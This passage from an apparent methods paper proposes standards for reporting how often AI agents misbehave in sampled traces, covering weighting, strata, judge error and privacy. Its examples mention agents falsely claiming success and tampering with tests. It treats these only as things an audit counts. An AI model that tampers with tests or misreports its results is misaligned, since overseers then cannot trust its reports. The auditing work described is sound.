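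Auditors also need to report traces on which the judge reached no verdict. An early version of CatchBench could not read five of one judge's answers and counted them as finding nothing wrong. One of the five answers was about a configuration with 337 unneeded capabilities. Treating the five as missing raised the judge's measured sensitivity from 74% to 84%.

Technical failures can have an even larger effect. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents chemistry questions and tools for looking up the answers. One model scored 52%, but the server had failed to process its tool calls in many runs. On the remaining runs, the model scored 97%. The paper recommends publishing each automatic label with the evidence for it, any human correction, and a note of whether the labeling question applied to the trace and whether anything cut the run short.

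### A reporting standard

The standard below combines this guidance with several new proposals. Each item prevents a specific error.

| What to report | Error it prevents | Existing guidance | New proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and unit | Applying a rate for failed runs, or for emails, to all runs | AAPOR | None |
| Frame and exclusions | Treating lost or unreadable traces as clean | AAPOR; Adeniji and colleagues | Count exclusions separately in each stratum |
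| Strata, quotas and caps | Mistaking the sample's mix of runs for the agents' | AAPOR, for quotas | Give the number of runs in every stratum before and after sampling |
| Selection within each stratum | Weighting convenient traces as if they were random | AAPOR | Publish the code or random seed for the draw |
| Selection probabilities | Leaving readers unable to recalculate the rate | AAPOR, for the weighting method | Release a probability with every trace's label |
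| Raw and weighted rates | Hiding how much the weights change the result | AAPOR, for whether the data are weighted | Print both rates side by side |
| Rate in each stratum | Comparing agents whose runs have different mixes | Kirgis and colleagues, for outcomes | Do this for every stratum, with counts |
| Confidence interval | Treating many runs of a few tasks as independent | AAPOR, for whether it allows for clustering | Calculate it by task if the auditor sampled tasks or the claim covers other tasks |
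| Judge error | Treating every flag as misbehavior | AAPOR; Dubois and colleagues; Kirgis and colleagues | Weight the validation sample and give error rates by stratum |

CatchBench's set of coding runs shows why a report needs both the counts and the method of selection. The runs come from a collection with 491 successes and 5,564 failures. Zhao and colleagues chose one batch, with 188 successes and 2,241 failures, then kept all the successes and the first 188 failures. Successes make up half of the resulting set but only 8.1% of the collection, and the researchers warn readers not to treat the set as a sample of the collection. The equal split is reasonable for their purpose of comparing methods of detecting failure.

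Zhao and colleagues took the first 188 failures in the file instead of drawing them at random. Giving each failure a weight of about 12 to estimate a rate for the batch is therefore right only if a run's position in the file is unrelated to how the agent behaved. Readers can see this problem because the researchers disclosed their selection rule, which the counts alone would not reveal.

The released data can be a table with one row per sampled trace, giving its task, stratum, selection probability, label and label source. Readers can use this table to recalculate the weighted rate, average over tasks instead of runs, or apply a different mix of domains. They can also calculate an interval by task if the report describes how the auditor sampled the tasks.

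An auditor with very little space should give the counts for each stratum first. A sample split by outcome needs six counts: the runs in the archive, the traces read and the violations found, each for successes and for failures. If the auditor drew the runs at random within each stratum, readers can use these counts to calculate the raw rate, the weighted rate, the rate for each stratum and a standard error.

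### Two statements about the example archive

Here is a misleading report of that sample:

> In a balanced audit of 400 traces, agents misbehaved in 6.75% of runs (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 9.2%).

The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence presents 6.75%, the rate in the sample, as the rate in the agents' runs. "Balanced" sounds like a mark of quality, but the equal split raised the figure. The interval narrowly excludes the true rate of 4.2%.

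A complete report of the same sample, with some invented details about the labeling, could read:

> We estimate that agents broke our rubric in 4.3% of the 10,000 runs in our archive (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 6.5%). The archive contains every run we made in June 2026, of which 80% were coding and 20% customer service. We excluded none. We drew 200 of the 7,600 successful runs and 200 of the 2,400 failed runs at random, and found violations in 4 of the successful runs (2.0%) and 23 of the failed runs (11.5%). We weighted each sampled successful run by 38 and each failed run by 12; the unweighted rate is 6.75%. Two people independently labeled every sampled trace. They disagreed on nine, and a third person decided those. The estimate would be 3.5% if all nine were clean and 5.1% if all nine were violations. The confidence interval does not account for labeling errors, and it does not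 apply to other tasks. We have published the task, outcome, selection probability and labels for all 400 traces.

The auditor drew individual runs from the whole archive, so this interval needs no adjustment for repeated tasks.

The range for the nine disputed traces shows how much the result depends on difficult labels. Two of the nine were successful runs, which have the larger weight. The range doesn't cover traces that both people mislabeled in the same way.

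### When the weights cannot be recovered

Auditors sometimes inherit traces without any record of how someone chose them. In the earlier example, engineers had saved 300 traces from 10,000 runs, and 45 of them contained misbehavior. An honest report could say:

> We read 300 traces that engineers had saved from 10,000 runs and found violations in 45. The engineers did not record why they saved each trace, so this is not a probability sample. The 15% rate in these traces does not estimate how often the agents misbehave, and we give no confidence interval. At least 0.45% of the 10,000 runs contain a violation.

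The 0.45% is the lower worst-case bound. The upper bound is 97.45%, so these traces reveal almost nothing about how common misbehavior is.

For samples like this, AAPOR requires researchers to say that they used a non-probability method and that they provide no measure of precision, and to explain how this may affect their conclusions. They may publish a measure of precision only if they define it and explain the model behind it, including how they checked its assumptions. An auditor could therefore add the 6.5% estimated earlier from run lengths, with the assumption behind it.

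Auditors who have lost the selection probabilities for individual traces may still know the size of each stratum. If they chose traces at random, they can publish an approximate weighted rate, like those given earlier for Harness-Bench, and say which differences in selection it doesn't correct for.

### Objections

An audit needs weights if it ranks failures by how common they are, but not if it only looks for kinds of failure. Suppose a half-and-half sample from the example archive contains 12 false claims of success, all in failed runs, and 6 cases of test tampering, all in successful runs. False claims appear twice as common in the sample, but they represent 144 runs in the archive, while the tampering represents 228. Auditors who don't want to use weights can list the kinds of failure without ranking them, or warn readers about the counts, as Harness-Bench does.

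Auditors who don't know the mix of tasks in deployment have good reason not to publish a deployment rate, but they can still weight to their own archive, whose mix they know. The raw rate is implicitly weighted too, by the sample's mix, which may match neither the archive nor any deployment. Auditors can report the rate under several weightings. They can also give the rate in each stratum, so that a company whose tasks resemble the benchmark's can weight them by its own mix of tasks.

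In the example archive, weighting reduces the variance of the rate. Over repeated half-and-half samples, the raw rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points and the weighted rate about 0.9, because weighting gives less influence to the failed runs, whose labels vary most. Weighting adds variance when misbehavior is equally common in every stratum, but then the raw rate has no bias to correct.

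For the sample of 380 failed and 20 successful runs, the auditor should report the weighted rate with its wide interval. Weighting raises the standard deviation of the estimated rate from about 1.4 points to 2.3, but the raw rate averages 11.2%, so it is consistently far from the true 4.2%.

Many readers want one number, and a headline or summary has little room for more. The first sentence of the complete statement can be used there on its own because it gives the weighted rate, the population and the interval. AAPOR's guidance on its 2021 rules allows short reports to refer to a full account of the methods. Under the 2026 code, researchers should make a reasonable effort to spare readers from having to search several sources or links, so a single methods page is better than details scattered across a paper, a blog post and a code repository. One number is not enough when the choice of weights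 changes the conclusion, such as which of two agents misbehaves less.

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish some traces in full. A customer service trace can contain names, addresses and payment details, and a coding trace can contain a company's private code. But readers can check the weighting without the text of the traces. The table of tasks, strata, probabilities and labels is usually much safer to release, although auditors may have to replace task names with codes or merge very small strata.

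Removing private text after publication may still leave it publicly available. Zhao and colleagues deleted the task descriptions from CatchBench's configuration records, partly because some contained contact details, but the descriptions are still accessible in the history of the project's public repository. A scan of the remaining records for seven kinds of personal information found none, though the researchers caution that indirect identifiers could remain.

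Outsiders who can't see the traces can check a study's arithmetic but not its labels. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details from the transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. The evaluators could then relabel a random sample from each stratum and publish how often their labels differ from the study's, without releasing any private text.
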